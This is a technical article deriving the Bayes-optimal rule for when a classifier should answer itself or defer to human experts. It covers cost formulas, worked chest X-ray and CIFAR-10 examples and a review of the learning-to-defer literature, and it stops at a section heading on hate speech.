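# The Bayes-optimal rule for choosing between a model and human experts in learning to defer

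## The problem of deciding who answers

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems able to answer a question themselves or hand it to someone else, usually a human specialist, whose answer is then final. One task is to find the choice that would be best for each input if all the relevant probabilities were known, which statisticians call the Bayes-optimal choice. The other is to train a network to approximate that choice from examples.

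*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example of a chest X-ray. A classifier can label the X-ray as showing pneumonia or not, and a second component decides whether to use that label or have a radiologist read the X-ray instead. The paper gives the decision to one or the other because people who get an AI's answer as a second opinion tend to rely on it even when it is wrong, and such pairings rarely do better than the human or the AI alone.

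### One film and its costs

The input $x$ is the film. Its label $Y$ is the right answer, which here is one of $n = 2$ labels, 1 for pneumonia and 2 for no pneumonia. Mozannar and colleagues suggest defining the right answer as the consensus of three or more radiologists, not including the one who reads the deferred films.

A film alone rarely determines the label. Suppose that 30% of patients whose films look like this one have pneumonia. The posterior $\eta_y(x)$ is the probability of label $y$ given the input $x$, so here $\eta_1(x) = 0.30$ and $\eta_2(x) = 0.70$. The most accurate answer a classifier can give from the film is "no pneumonia", which is right 70% of the time.

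An expert is a person, or a fixed outside model, whose answer $M$ the system passes on unchanged. For example, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) considers small language models that pass hard queries to larger, more expensive ones. The relevant property of an expert is its accuracy at $x$, the probability $P(M = Y \mid x)$ that its answer is right given the input. We assume this is 0.85 for our radiologist.

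A radiologist can be right 85% of the time on a film that supports only 70% accuracy by using information that is not in the film. The study *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, meaning the reason for the scan, the vital signs and the lab results. A classifier that takes only the image as input has no access to this history. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) model this difference by giving the expert a separate source of information, $Z$, which the system may lack, for example for privacy reasons.

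The system has to choose from $x$ alone, before the expert answers, so it cannot use $Z$ or $M$. Suppose half the patients with films like this one have an informative history, and the radiologist is right on 95% of those and on 75% of the rest. The system cannot tell which half this patient belongs to, so it can use only the average, 0.85. Waiting for the radiologist's answer before choosing would save none of the radiologist's time.

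If mistakes are equally bad whoever makes them, deferring to an expert without extra information can never beat choosing the best label. Suppose the expert is a second model reading the same film, so that its answer is a fixed function $m(x)$. It is right with probability $\eta_{m(x)}(x)$, which cannot exceed the largest posterior, 70% for our film. In practice deferring to such an expert often helps anyway, because a real classifier only estimates the posterior, and a small one may estimate it badly. Some of the theory nonetheless treats experts as functions of $x$. This leaves the form of the optimal rule unchanged but omits the extra information, which is the main reason for asking a human.

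To compare a label with a radiologist, the system needs both on one list. An entity is anything it can choose for an input: one of the $n$ labels or one of the $J$ experts. Two labels and one radiologist make three entities. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, number the labels $1$ to $n$ and the experts $n+1$ to $n+J$, and attach two charges to each entity $j$. The system pays the error weight $\alpha_j$ when the answer of entity $j$ is wrong. It pays the fee $\beta_j$ whenever it uses entity $j$, right or wrong. The expected cost of choosing $j$ is therefore

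$$C_j(x) = \alpha_j \, P(\text{the answer of } j \text{ is wrong} \mid x) + \beta_j .$$

We set every error weight to 1, so one mistake is the unit of loss. Labels carry no fee, which is the usual assumption in this literature. The radiologist's fee is 0.05, a twentieth of the loss from one mistake.

| Entity | Chance of a wrong answer | Error weight | Fee | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, pneumonia | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
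| Label 2, no pneumonia | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Radiologist | 0.15 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The optimal policy is the top-1 rule, which chooses the single entity with the lowest expected cost for each input. The proof is short because, with no limit on referrals, the choice on one film doesn't affect the cost of any other. Here the rule sends the film to the radiologist. If the fee rose to 0.20, the radiologist's expected cost would be 0.35, so the system would answer "no pneumonia", with a 30% chance of missing a case.

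A missed pneumonia should arguably be penalized more than a false alarm. A higher error weight on label 2 can do this, because with only two labels, a wrong answer of "no pneumonia" is always a missed pneumonia. The radiologist's two kinds of mistake share a single weight, so they can't be penalized differently.

Two figures describe the system's performance over many films. Coverage is the share of films the model answers itself. System accuracy is the combined accuracy of the model and experts after deferral. Suppose that, of 1,000 films, the model answers 800 and gets 744 right, and the radiologist reads the other 200 and gets 170 right. Coverage is 80% and system accuracy is 91.4%. If the model would have gotten only 110 of those 200 right, its accuracy on all 1,000 films would have been 85.4%. Neither figure includes fees, and a system that follows the top-1 rule with substantial fees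 will give up some accuracy to save on them.

In 2023, *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined chest X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. An AI that read first and deferred to a physician when uncertain reached an accuracy of 0.869, against 0.847 for the AI alone and 0.808 for the physician alone, with coverage of up to 79%. The confidence intervals for the first two accuracies overlap considerably. The AI deferred when it was uncertain, which is different from expecting the physician to do better on that X-ray.

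The more recent result is mixed. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 X-rays with readings by actual radiologists, whereas most earlier work had simulated the human. The AI alone scored 92.0% and the pooled radiologists 91.9%. Ordinary deferral between the two scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When Sun and colleagues added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, system accuracy rose to 97.5% with 38.2% of cases deferred. In the vocabulary above, this option is an additional expert, because the same radiologists count as one expert without the AI's help and as another with it. Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary deferral failed because the dataset was small enough for the model to overfit. On two larger datasets, ordinary deferral did beat both the AI and the human, though the AI's answers there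 were simulated.

### Two ways to write the system

The first way keeps two functions apart. A classifier $h$ gives a label $h(x)$, and a rejector $r$ decides whether to use it. In Mozannar and Sontag's version $r(x) = 0$ means that the classifier answers and $r(x) = 1$ that the expert does. If only mistakes cost anything, the loss on one film is

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) = 0] + \mathbb{1}[m \neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) = 1],$$

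where each indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the answer the expert gives on that film. Only one of the two terms can be non-zero, since only one party answers. For $J$ experts, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, let the rejector take any value from 0 to $J$, so that it also says whom to ask. This form is handy when the classifier already exists and nobody can retrain it, perhaps because a vendor owns it. Sun and colleagues worked that way, training only the rejector.

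A score-based model has no separate rejector. It gives every label and every expert a score, $n + J$ in all, and picks the highest. For our film, the scores might be 0.4 for pneumonia, 1.1 for no pneumonia and 1.6 for the radiologist, so the system defers to the radiologist. The scores need not be probabilities or costs, because only their order matters. The model follows the top-1 rule as long as the highest score always goes to an entity with the lowest expected cost.

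It is easy to translate between a separate rejector and an extra score for declining. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) does this for a system that can decline to answer. Its rejector returns a real number $r(x)$, and the system declines when $r(x) \leq 0$. The equivalent score for declining is the highest label score minus $r(x)$. With label scores of 0.4 and 1.1 and $r(x) = -0.5$, that score is $1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6$, the highest of the three, so the system declines. A positive $r(x)$ would put it below 1.1, and the system would answer. The sign convention for $r(x)$ differs between papers, which often causes confusion.

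If the functions can take any shape, both forms can express the same decisions, and the optimal rule does not depend on which form we use. This is no longer true when the functions are restricted. Mao and colleagues give an example with points spread evenly over a disc and two possible labels. A straight line divides the disc into two regions. In the first region, both labels are equally likely at every point. In the second, another straight line separates the labels perfectly. If the penalty for declining is less than half the penalty for a mistake, the best policy is to decline throughout the first region and use the second line to predict labels in the other.

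A linear classifier with a linear rejector can decline every input on one side of a line. If the model instead uses linear scores, with $f(x)$ for one label, $-f(x)$ for the other and $g(x)$ for declining, it declines where $g(x) \geq |f(x)|$. That region is the overlap of two half-planes, which is in general a wedge rather than one side of a line. A more complicated $g$ fixes this. The score-based form can therefore still describe the best choice, but the example shows that the form can matter when one has to pick a family of functions to train.

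### From rejection to deferral

Letting a classifier decline to answer is a much older idea than letting it defer to an expert. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes an optimum rule for rejecting an input and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. In this setting, called abstention, the system incurs a fixed penalty for declining, regardless of who handles the input afterwards or how well. Later work mostly changed how the system declines. Selective classification, which dates from 2010, limits how often the system may decline instead of penalizing each rejection. In 2016, Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri introduced a separate rejector, arguing that a threshold on the classifier's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is itself Bayes-optimal.

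A fixed penalty for abstaining describes a radiologist poorly, because radiologists are more accurate on some films than on others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) replaced the fixed penalty with an actual decision-maker. Their model can output PASS, and the resulting loss depends on how well the decision-maker handles that case. They called this learning to defer and presented it as a generalisation of learning to reject.

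Mozannar and Sontag (2020) reduced the problem to cost-sensitive learning, an existing machine learning problem in which different choices carry different penalties. Each film has $n + 1$ penalties, one for each label and one for deferring, and the system incurs the penalty for the option it picks. If the penalty for deferring is the same on every film, the problem becomes Chow's. The reduction also gave them a smooth training loss, or surrogate loss, whose minimiser agrees with the optimal rule.

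When deferring is treated as one more option alongside the labels, each expert adds another option. Verma and colleagues worked this out for the case where only mistakes count. Mao, Mohri and Zhong then allowed much more general costs in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). Their natural example is an error weight plus a fee for each expert. Montreuil and colleagues (2025) applied both terms to the labels as well, so one formula for $C_j(x)$ can cover every entity.

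The latest work questions both the limit to a single answer and the use of a shared list for labels and experts. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, ICLR 2026) lets the system consult the $k$ most cost-effective entities, with the top-1 rule as the case $k = 1$. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that models trained to score labels and experts together underfit when experts duplicate one another, neglect rare specialists and get worse as the pool of experts grows. It attributes all three faults to treating labels and experts as actions in one scored model. These are faults in training, and the optimal rule still compares every label and every expert by expected cost, however those costs are estimated.

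## Deriving the lowest-expected-cost rule

In the chest film example, the top-1 rule picked the smallest of three numbers. The proof that no other policy has a lower average cost is easier to follow with a slightly larger example that has three labels and two experts. Suppose the posterior for some input $x$ is $(0.55, 0.30, 0.15)$. Expert A is right with probability 0.80 and charges a fee of 0.10. Expert B is right with probability 0.90 and charges 0.25. All error weights are 1, and labels have no fee.

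### The deferral loss

From here on, $h(x)$ stands for the system's whole choice on input $x$, a number from 1 to $n+J$, and no longer just for a classifier's label. The deferral loss is the amount the system pays for that choice, given the true label $y$ and the experts' answers $m$. Montreuil and colleagues, in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, start from a version that treats labels and experts separately:

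$$\ell(h(x), y, m) = \mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) \leq n] + \sum_{j=n+1}^{n+J} c_j(y, m)\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) = j].$$

The first term is 1 when the output is a wrong label and 0 otherwise. Without its second indicator, every deferral would count as a mistake, because an expert's number never equals a label. The sum is the cost of the chosen expert, or 0 if there is none. Expert $j$ has cost $c_j(y, m) = \alpha_j \mathbb{1}[m_j \neq y] + \beta_j$, where $m_j$ is that expert's answer.

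Predicting a label is also an action with a cost, so the split is unnecessary. If label $j$ costs $c_j(y, m) = \alpha_j \mathbb{1}[j \neq y] + \beta_j$, then setting $\alpha_j = 1$ and $\beta_j = 0$ gives back the first term. The whole loss becomes one sum over entities:

$$\ell(h(x), y, m) = \sum_{j=1}^{n+J} c_j(y, m)\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) = j].$$

Exactly one indicator equals 1, so the sum is the cost of the chosen entity. Suppose the true label is 2 and both experts get it right. The five costs are then 1, 0, 1, 0.10 and 0.25, so a system that chose expert A incurs a cost of 0.10. If A had been wrong, that cost would have been 1.10.

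Montreuil and colleagues wanted the single sum because they also let the system choose several entities at once, and a set containing both labels and experts is neither a prediction nor a deferral. When the system chooses only one entity, the single sum lets the proof treat prediction and deferral together.

### From the loss to the rule

The quantity to minimise is the risk, which is the average loss over inputs, labels and expert answers:

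$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X), Y, M)].$$

Fix one input $x$ and average only over what can still vary, which is the true label and the experts' answers. The choice $h(x)$ can't vary, because the system makes it from $x$ alone. The indicators are therefore constants, and the averaging affects only the costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), Y, M) \mid X = x] = \sum_{j=1}^{n+J} \mathbb{E}[c_j(Y, M) \mid X = x]\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) = j] = C_{h(x)}(x).$$

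The last step holds because the expected value of an indicator is the probability of its event. The probability of a wrong answer is $1 - \eta_j(x)$ for label $j$ and $1 - P(M_j = Y \mid x)$ for expert $j$.

An expert may be better at some labels than at others, but only the overall accuracy at $x$ enters the formula. Mozannar and Sontag obtain it by weighting the expert's accuracy on each label by the posterior of that label. If A is right on 80% of such inputs when the label is 1, on 90% when it is 2 and on 60% when it is 3, then

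$$P(M_A = Y \mid x) = 0.55 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.60 = 0.80.$$

Averaging over all inputs turns the risk into an average of expected costs, $R(h) = \mathbb{E}[C_{h(X)}(X)]$. Whatever entity $h$ chooses at $x$, its expected cost is at least the smallest on the list. The same inequality must hold on average:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[C_{h(X)}(X)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j} C_j(X)\Big].$$

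The right-hand side doesn't depend on $h$, so it is a floor under the risk of every possible rule. The top-1 rule,

$$h^*(x) \in \arg\min_{j \in \{1, \dots, n+J\}} C_j(x),$$

reaches the floor at every input, which makes it optimal. For the five entities of the example, the numbers are as follows.

| Entity | Chance of a wrong answer | Fee | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
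| Label 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Label 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Expert A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Expert B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The rule chooses A, although B is more accurate, because switching from A to B would reduce expected error by 0.10 but add 0.15 in fees. The rule would choose B if B's fee fell below 0.20, and the system would answer by itself if the posterior probability of label 1 rose above 0.70.

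The rule averages the costs before taking the minimum because the system sees only $x$. If the system also knew the correct label, it could predict that label on every input at a cost of 0, since predicting a label adds no cost of its own. Without that knowledge, it has to compare average costs, and the lowest average here is 0.30.

Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the expected cost is then a weighted average of the entities' expected costs, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Tossing a coin between A and B, for example, gives an expected cost of 0.325 at this input.

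The rule does not depend on how often an input occurs. If a hospital begins to see difficult films more often, its average cost will change, but the best choice for each film stays the same as long as the posterior and the experts' accuracy for that film do not change.

### Ties and measurability

When two entities share the lowest expected cost, either choice is optimal, and papers break the tie differently. Mozannar and Sontag's rule defers when the expert is exactly as good as the best label, whereas the rule in Montreuil and colleagues' *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* lets the classifier answer. Mao and colleagues' *Principled Approaches* allows any convention fixed in advance.

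All these tie-breaking conventions have the same risk, but they can produce different coverage. Suppose B is unavailable and A's fee is 0.25, so that A and label 1 both cost 0.45. If a tenth of all inputs have this same tie, choosing label 1 instead of A for all of them changes coverage by ten percentage points and leaves the average cost the same. Reported coverage can therefore depend on the tie-breaking convention as well as the optimal rule.

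There is also a technical question of whether the rule has an average cost at all. The risk $R(h)$ makes sense only if the set of inputs that $h$ sends to each entity is measurable, meaning that the distribution of inputs assigns it a probability. Suppose ties go to the entity with the lowest number. The inputs that go to entity $j$ are then those where

$$C_j(x) < C_i(x) \text{ for all } i < j \quad\text{and}\quad C_j(x) \leq C_i(x) \text{ for all } i > j.$$

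Each inequality compares two measurable functions, so it defines a measurable set, and the intersection of finitely many measurable sets is measurable. With infinitely many entities, there might be no lowest cost. For example, if entity $k$ had cost $0.30 + 1/k$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, each entity would have a higher cost than the next.

The expected costs are conditional averages, which are uniquely defined only up to a set of inputs with probability zero. Formal statements of the rule therefore hold "almost surely". Bad choices on such a set don't change a rule's risk.

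### How much another rule loses

Subtracting the floor from the risk of an arbitrary rule $h$ gives its excess risk:

$$R(h) - R(h^*) = \mathbb{E}\Big[C_{h(X)}(X) - \min_j C_j(X)\Big].$$

The excess risk is the average gap between the expected cost of the entity chosen and the lowest expected cost available. In the example, a rule that always asks the most accurate expert would choose B, whose expected cost is 0.05 above the lowest. A rule that never defers would answer with label 1, whose expected cost is 0.15 above the lowest. If the rule that never defers had this gap on a fifth of all inputs and chose optimally on the rest, its excess risk would be $0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.03$.

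Mao and colleagues write the gap at one input in terms of scores instead of costs. A label's score is its posterior, and an expert's score is 1 minus its expected cost. Here the three labels score 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and the two experts score 0.70 and 0.65. The gap for choosing label 1 is $0.70 - 0.55 = 0.15$, as before.

The formula also shows that how often a rule disagrees with the optimal rule is, by itself, a poor guide to its risk. A rule can make different choices from the optimal rule on half of all inputs and still have nearly the same risk, if the entities the two rules choose on those inputs have nearly the same expected cost.

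A real system has to estimate the expected costs. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected cost, choosing the entity with the lowest estimate adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the lowest achievable expected cost on that input. The chosen entity's true cost is at most $\varepsilon$ above its estimate. That estimate is no higher than the estimate for the entity with the lowest true cost, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above that entity's true cost. Montreuil and colleagues use the same argument in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, with errors in the posterior and in the experts' estimated accuracy. In the example, A's expected cost is 0.05 lower than the next lowest. If every estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, the errors can close a gap of at most 0.04, so the system is sure to choose A.

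### Separate rejectors, scores and longer lists

A system with a separate classifier and rejector reaches the same optimum. Call the classifier $f$, since $h$ now stands for the whole choice. Each classifier $f$ and rejector $r$ together define a choice function that picks label $f(x)$ if $r(x) = 0$ and expert $r(x)$ otherwise. Conversely, any choice function $h$ can be written as such a pair. Where $h$ picks a label, set $f(x)$ to that label and $r(x)$ to 0. Where $h$ picks an expert, set $r(x)$ to that expert and let $f(x)$ be any label.

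Both conversions leave the loss on every single example unchanged. The two forms therefore have the same set of achievable risks, and the same minimum. One can also see this from the costs, because the minimum of a list is the smaller of the minima of its two parts:

$$\min_j C_j(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{j \leq n} C_j(x),\; \min_{j > n} C_j(x)\Big\} = \min\{0.45,\, 0.30\} = 0.30.$$

In their proof, Mozannar and Sontag first find the best label at each input, ignoring the rejector, and then defer where the expert is expected to do at least as well. The resulting classifier and rejector are an optimal pair, but not the only one, because the classifier's label has no effect on inputs that go to an expert. For the example input, a classifier that answered "3" would not change the expected cost, since A answers instead.

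If a vendor has fixed the classifier, its answer replaces the $n$ labels on the list. Suppose it answers "2" on the example input. The expected costs are then 0.70, 0.30 and 0.35, and A still has the lowest. If no expert were available, the system's expected cost would be 0.70 instead of 0.45, and no rejector could recover the difference.

A score-based model makes the optimal choice as long as its scores rank the entity with the lowest expected cost first. For example, scores of 5, 4, 3, 6 and 0 for the five entities still lead to the optimal choice, even though they rank B last and B has the second-lowest expected cost. The rest of the order matters only when the system consults more than one entity.

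Rescaling only some of the scores can change the choice. In the list 0.55, 0.30, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.65, doubling the label scores would raise label 1 from 0.55 to 1.10, above A's 0.70.

The proof does not depend on what the entities are, so it extends to longer lists of them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) lets the system choose both an expert and a piece of information to buy for that expert. In its example, a bank screens a transaction for fraud with one of two models. Either model can use the transaction alone, add the account's recent history, or add a report on the customer's device. This gives six pairs of model and information, each with an expected error and a combined fee. The bank must choose a pair before it sees the history or the report, so the optimal policy is again to choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

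The option to buy information can never raise the optimal risk, because the old choices remain available. It lowers the risk only if it lowers the minimum expected cost on some inputs. The same holds for a better expert. If B's accuracy in the five-entity example rose from 0.90 to 0.94, B's expected cost would fall to 0.31, which is still more than A's, so the optimal cost at that input wouldn't change.

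### Who proved what

Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule for one expert when only mistakes have a cost, as Proposition 2 of their 2020 paper. Their general loss allows any cost for a wrong label and any cost for deferring, and they note that it can easily include a cost for querying the expert that may vary with the input.

Their Proposition 1 covers a general list of costs and states that the minimiser of their surrogate loss picks the option with the lowest expected cost. The proof identifies this option as the Bayes-optimal one but doesn't derive this separately. They left the case of several experts to future work.

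Mao and colleagues extended the loss to several experts and derived the lowest achievable expected cost at each input. Montreuil and colleagues state the formula with $n$ labels, $J$ experts, and both charges on every entity as Lemma 4.6 of *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*. They credit the lemma to Mozannar and Sontag and do not prove it separately, but their proof for the best $k$ entities includes it as the case $k = 1$.

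The credit to Mozannar and Sontag seems fair, even though their paper has only one expert. Once deferral is an entry in a list of costs, the argument is the same however many entries belong to experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* gives a line-by-line proof for $J$ experts in the case where only mistakes have a cost.

### What the proof assumes

The proof lets $h$ be any measurable function of $x$, so $h$ can make the best choice at each input separately. A model limited to a smaller family of functions may be unable to do this. In an extreme case, the system must choose the same entity for every input. If half the inputs look like the example and the other half have the posterior $(0.05, 0.05, 0.90)$ and the same expert accuracies, the best fixed choice is A, with a risk of 0.30. Choosing separately would select A on the first half and label 3 on the second, for a risk of $(0.30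 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20$.

Mao and colleagues call the difference, here 0.10, the minimizability gap. It is zero when every measurable function is available and generally positive otherwise. With a restricted family, the best choice also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. If the second kind made up 90% of inputs, the best fixed choice would be label 3, with a risk of 0.175.

The choice on one input must also not restrict the choices on other inputs. If A could read only a hundred cases a day, sending A this one might displace another that needed A more, and $C_A(x)$ doesn't include that loss. A limit on referrals therefore requires a different argument.

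The derivation also assumes that the experts' behaviour does not depend on the routing. The lower bound $\mathbb{E}[\min_j C_j(X)]$ is the same for every rule only if the costs $C_j(x)$ are the same for every rule. A radiologist who receives only difficult films might tire, or might get better at them with practice. Changing $h$ would then change $C_j(x)$, and choosing the lowest cost under the current routing might not be optimal.

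Change is easier to handle when it doesn't depend on the routing. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) keeps the posterior fixed and lets the expert's accuracy vary with time. The optimal rule then compares the posterior probability of the best label with the expert's accuracy at that moment, as if time were part of the input.

Finally, the system must use exactly one answer, unchanged. The proof therefore holds whether or not A and B tend to make the same mistakes, because the expected cost of A depends only on how often A is wrong, and likewise for B. If the system combined their answers, its error rate would depend on how often they are wrong together, which can't be calculated from the five expected costs.

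## One expert, with only errors charged

The rule is simplest with one expert and no cost except mistakes. With every error weight at 1 and every fee at 0, the expected cost of an entity is just its chance of being wrong. The cheapest label is then the most probable one, and the expert costs no more than that label when

$$1 - P(M = Y \mid x) \;\leq\; 1 - \max_y \eta_y(x).$$

Rearranging gives Proposition 2 of Mozannar and Sontag. With $f^*$ for the classifier and $r^*$ for the rejector, where $r^*(x) = 1$ means "defer", the optimal pair is

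$$f^*(x) \in \arg\max_y \eta_y(x), \qquad r^*(x) = \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_y \eta_y(x) \leq P(M = Y \mid x)\Big].$$

The system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable label. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes this as a generalisation of Chow's rule for abstaining, with the expert's accuracy in place of a fixed penalty.

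For the chest film, the model's best label has a posterior of 0.70 and the radiologist has a 0.85 chance of being right, so the radiologist reads it. Without the fee of 0.05, the system defers on any film whose best label has a posterior of up to 0.85. With the fee, the cutoff was 0.80.

The system's overall accuracy is at least as high as that of the best classifier alone or the expert alone. It is higher than both if the classifier is better on some inputs and the expert on others. An expert who is less accurate overall than the classifier can therefore still improve the system.

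### The expert's accuracy at one input

The number on the right of the comparison is the expert's accuracy on inputs like this one, which can be far from the expert's average accuracy. Suppose the most probable label has posterior probability 0.70 for each of two films, but the radiologist is right 85% of the time on films like the first and 60% on films like the second, perhaps because the second is badly exposed. The system should defer on the first film and answer on the second. A threshold on the model's confidence can't separate them, because the confidence is the same for both.

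Real people vary in this way. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator from crowdworkers' labels for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten classes. The simulated annotator was right on 95.2% of all images, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

If $z$ stands for the information that only the expert sees, the accuracy at $x$ averages over it:

$$P(M = Y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(M = Y \mid x, z).$$

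This averaging can lower the system's accuracy. On a clearer film, where "no pneumonia" has a posterior of 0.90, the radiologist's accuracy is again 0.85, the average of 0.95 with an informative history and 0.75 without. The system therefore answers by itself and is right 90% of the time. If the hospital's records showed which patients had an informative history, without revealing its contents or changing the odds of pneumonia, the system would defer on those patients and answer for the rest, with an accuracy of $(0.95 + 0.90)/2 = 0.925$. Mozannar and Sontag regard finding the inputs to defer, without access to the expert's side information, as the hard part of the problem.

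The rule does not depend on which wrong answer the expert gives. Even with a thousand labels, the system needs to estimate only one thing about the expert, the probability that the expert's answer is right.

### An expert who knows half the classes

Mozannar and Sontag also built artificial experts for CIFAR-10 whose accuracy is easy to calculate. One of them labels the first five classes perfectly. On an image from any other class, it picks one of the ten labels uniformly at random, so it is right one time in ten. Let $S(x)$ be the total posterior probability of the first five classes. The expert's accuracy at $x$ is then

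$$P(M = Y \mid x) = S(x) + 0.1\,(1 - S(x)) = 0.1 + 0.9\,S(x).$$

Suppose an image belongs to class 2 with probability 0.6 and to class 7 with probability 0.4. The expert is right with probability $0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. This is higher than the 0.60 for the best label, class 2, so the system defers. If the two probabilities are swapped, the expert's accuracy falls to $0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.46$. This is lower than the 0.60 for the best label, now class 7, so the system predicts class 7.

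If the two images are equally common, the classifier alone is right 60% of the time and the expert alone 55%. The rule is right $(0.64 + 0.60)/2 = 62\%$ of the time. If the system used the expert's average accuracy of 0.55 for both images, it would never defer and would lose this gain.

When the most probable label is one of the first five, the system should always defer, because that label's posterior is at most $S(x)$, and $S(x)$ is at most $0.1 + 0.9\,S(x)$. When the most probable label is outside the expert's field, the answer depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. Consider a blurry image with probability 0.30 for class 7, 0.45 spread over the other four classes outside the expert's field, and 0.25 for the first five together. The expert has a 75% chance of guessing, but its accuracy is still $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.325$. This is slightly higher than the 0.30 for class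 7, so the system should defer.

The last case shows that "defer if the image is probably from the first five classes" is not quite the optimal rule. As one of their baselines, Mozannar and Sontag trained a rejector to recognise the expert's classes, and they described deferring on exactly those classes as Bayes-optimal in this setup. This is correct if every image determines its class with certainty, but then the best classifier makes no mistakes either, so deferring doesn't improve accuracy. The expert can raise the optimal accuracy only on images that leave some doubt about the class, and those require the full comparison.

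### Does the rule ignore dependence?

Wei, Cao and Feng (2024), in *Exploiting Human-AI Dependence for Learning to Defer*, object that the original form of the optimal rule leaves out the dependence between the model and the expert. The objection seems fair at first, because the rule compares the model's accuracy with the expert's, and neither of these separate accuracies shows whether the expert tends to be right on the cases the model gets wrong.

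Write $A$ for the event that the model's label is right and $B$ for the event that the expert's answer is right. Each accuracy splits into two parts:

$$P(A \mid x) = P(A \text{ and } B \mid x) + P(A \text{ and not } B \mid x),$$
$$P(B \mid x) = P(A \text{ and } B \mid x) + P(B \text{ and not } A \mid x).$$

The event "both right" contributes the same amount to each side of the comparison. Removing it leaves an equivalent rule, which is to defer when

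$$P(A \text{ and not } B \mid x) \;\leq\; P(B \text{ and not } A \mid x).$$

The system defers if the probability that only the expert is right is at least as high as the probability that only the model is right. Dependence between the expert and the model changes both probabilities by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the decision.

For the chest film, accuracies of 0.70 and 0.85 are compatible with many patterns of dependence. The table gives the two extremes and the case of independence.

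| Pattern | Both right | Only the model right | Only the radiologist right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right whenever the model is | 0.700 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Independent | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| Never both wrong | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0 |

In every row the radiologist's advantage is 0.15. The same subtraction works for the image that has probability 0.6 of being class 2. The expert knows class 2, so whenever the model is right, the expert is too. The expert alone is right with probability 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04.

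Montreuil and colleagues also hold in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* that the posterior and each expert's accuracy at $x$ are sufficient for the optimal decision, even if the experts' successes are not independent of each other.

Dependence does affect the chance that at least one of the two is right, which ranges from 0.85 in the first row to 1 in the last. This chance limits what a system could achieve if it somehow knew afterwards whom to believe. The rows also describe different radiologists. The model predicts "no pneumonia", so in the first row the radiologist is right about every healthy patient but misses half of the pneumonias. In the last row, the radiologist catches every pneumonia but raises false alarms for about a fifth of the healthy patients. A hospital would surely care about this difference, but a loss that assigns 1 to any mistake can't reflect it.

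The stronger part of the objection concerns training. Wei and colleagues restate the optimum as what they call dependent Bayes optimality, which makes the pattern of dependence explicit. They use this form to derive a principle for when to defer and a new surrogate loss. The loss is consistent, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted model it leads to the same decisions as the original rule. Any advantage must therefore come from learning those decisions better from limited data.

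Suppose the model is fixed and its errors are independent of the radiologist's. On 1,000 films like ours, both are right on 595 on average and both are wrong on 45, so these 640 films give no reason to prefer either one. Exactly one of them is right on each of the other 360, and the radiologist is right on 255 of those, or 71%. A rejector could learn from such films alone, by deferring wherever the radiologist's share is at least one half.

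Wei and colleagues (2024) report that their loss outperformed earlier ones on synthetic and real-world data. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline on image datasets that included chest X-rays and pathology slides, and found their own method more accurate at equal coverage. Their method can also choose among several experts and combine an expert's answer with the model's, so the comparison doesn't show how much modelling the dependence helps.

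### A test on hate speech

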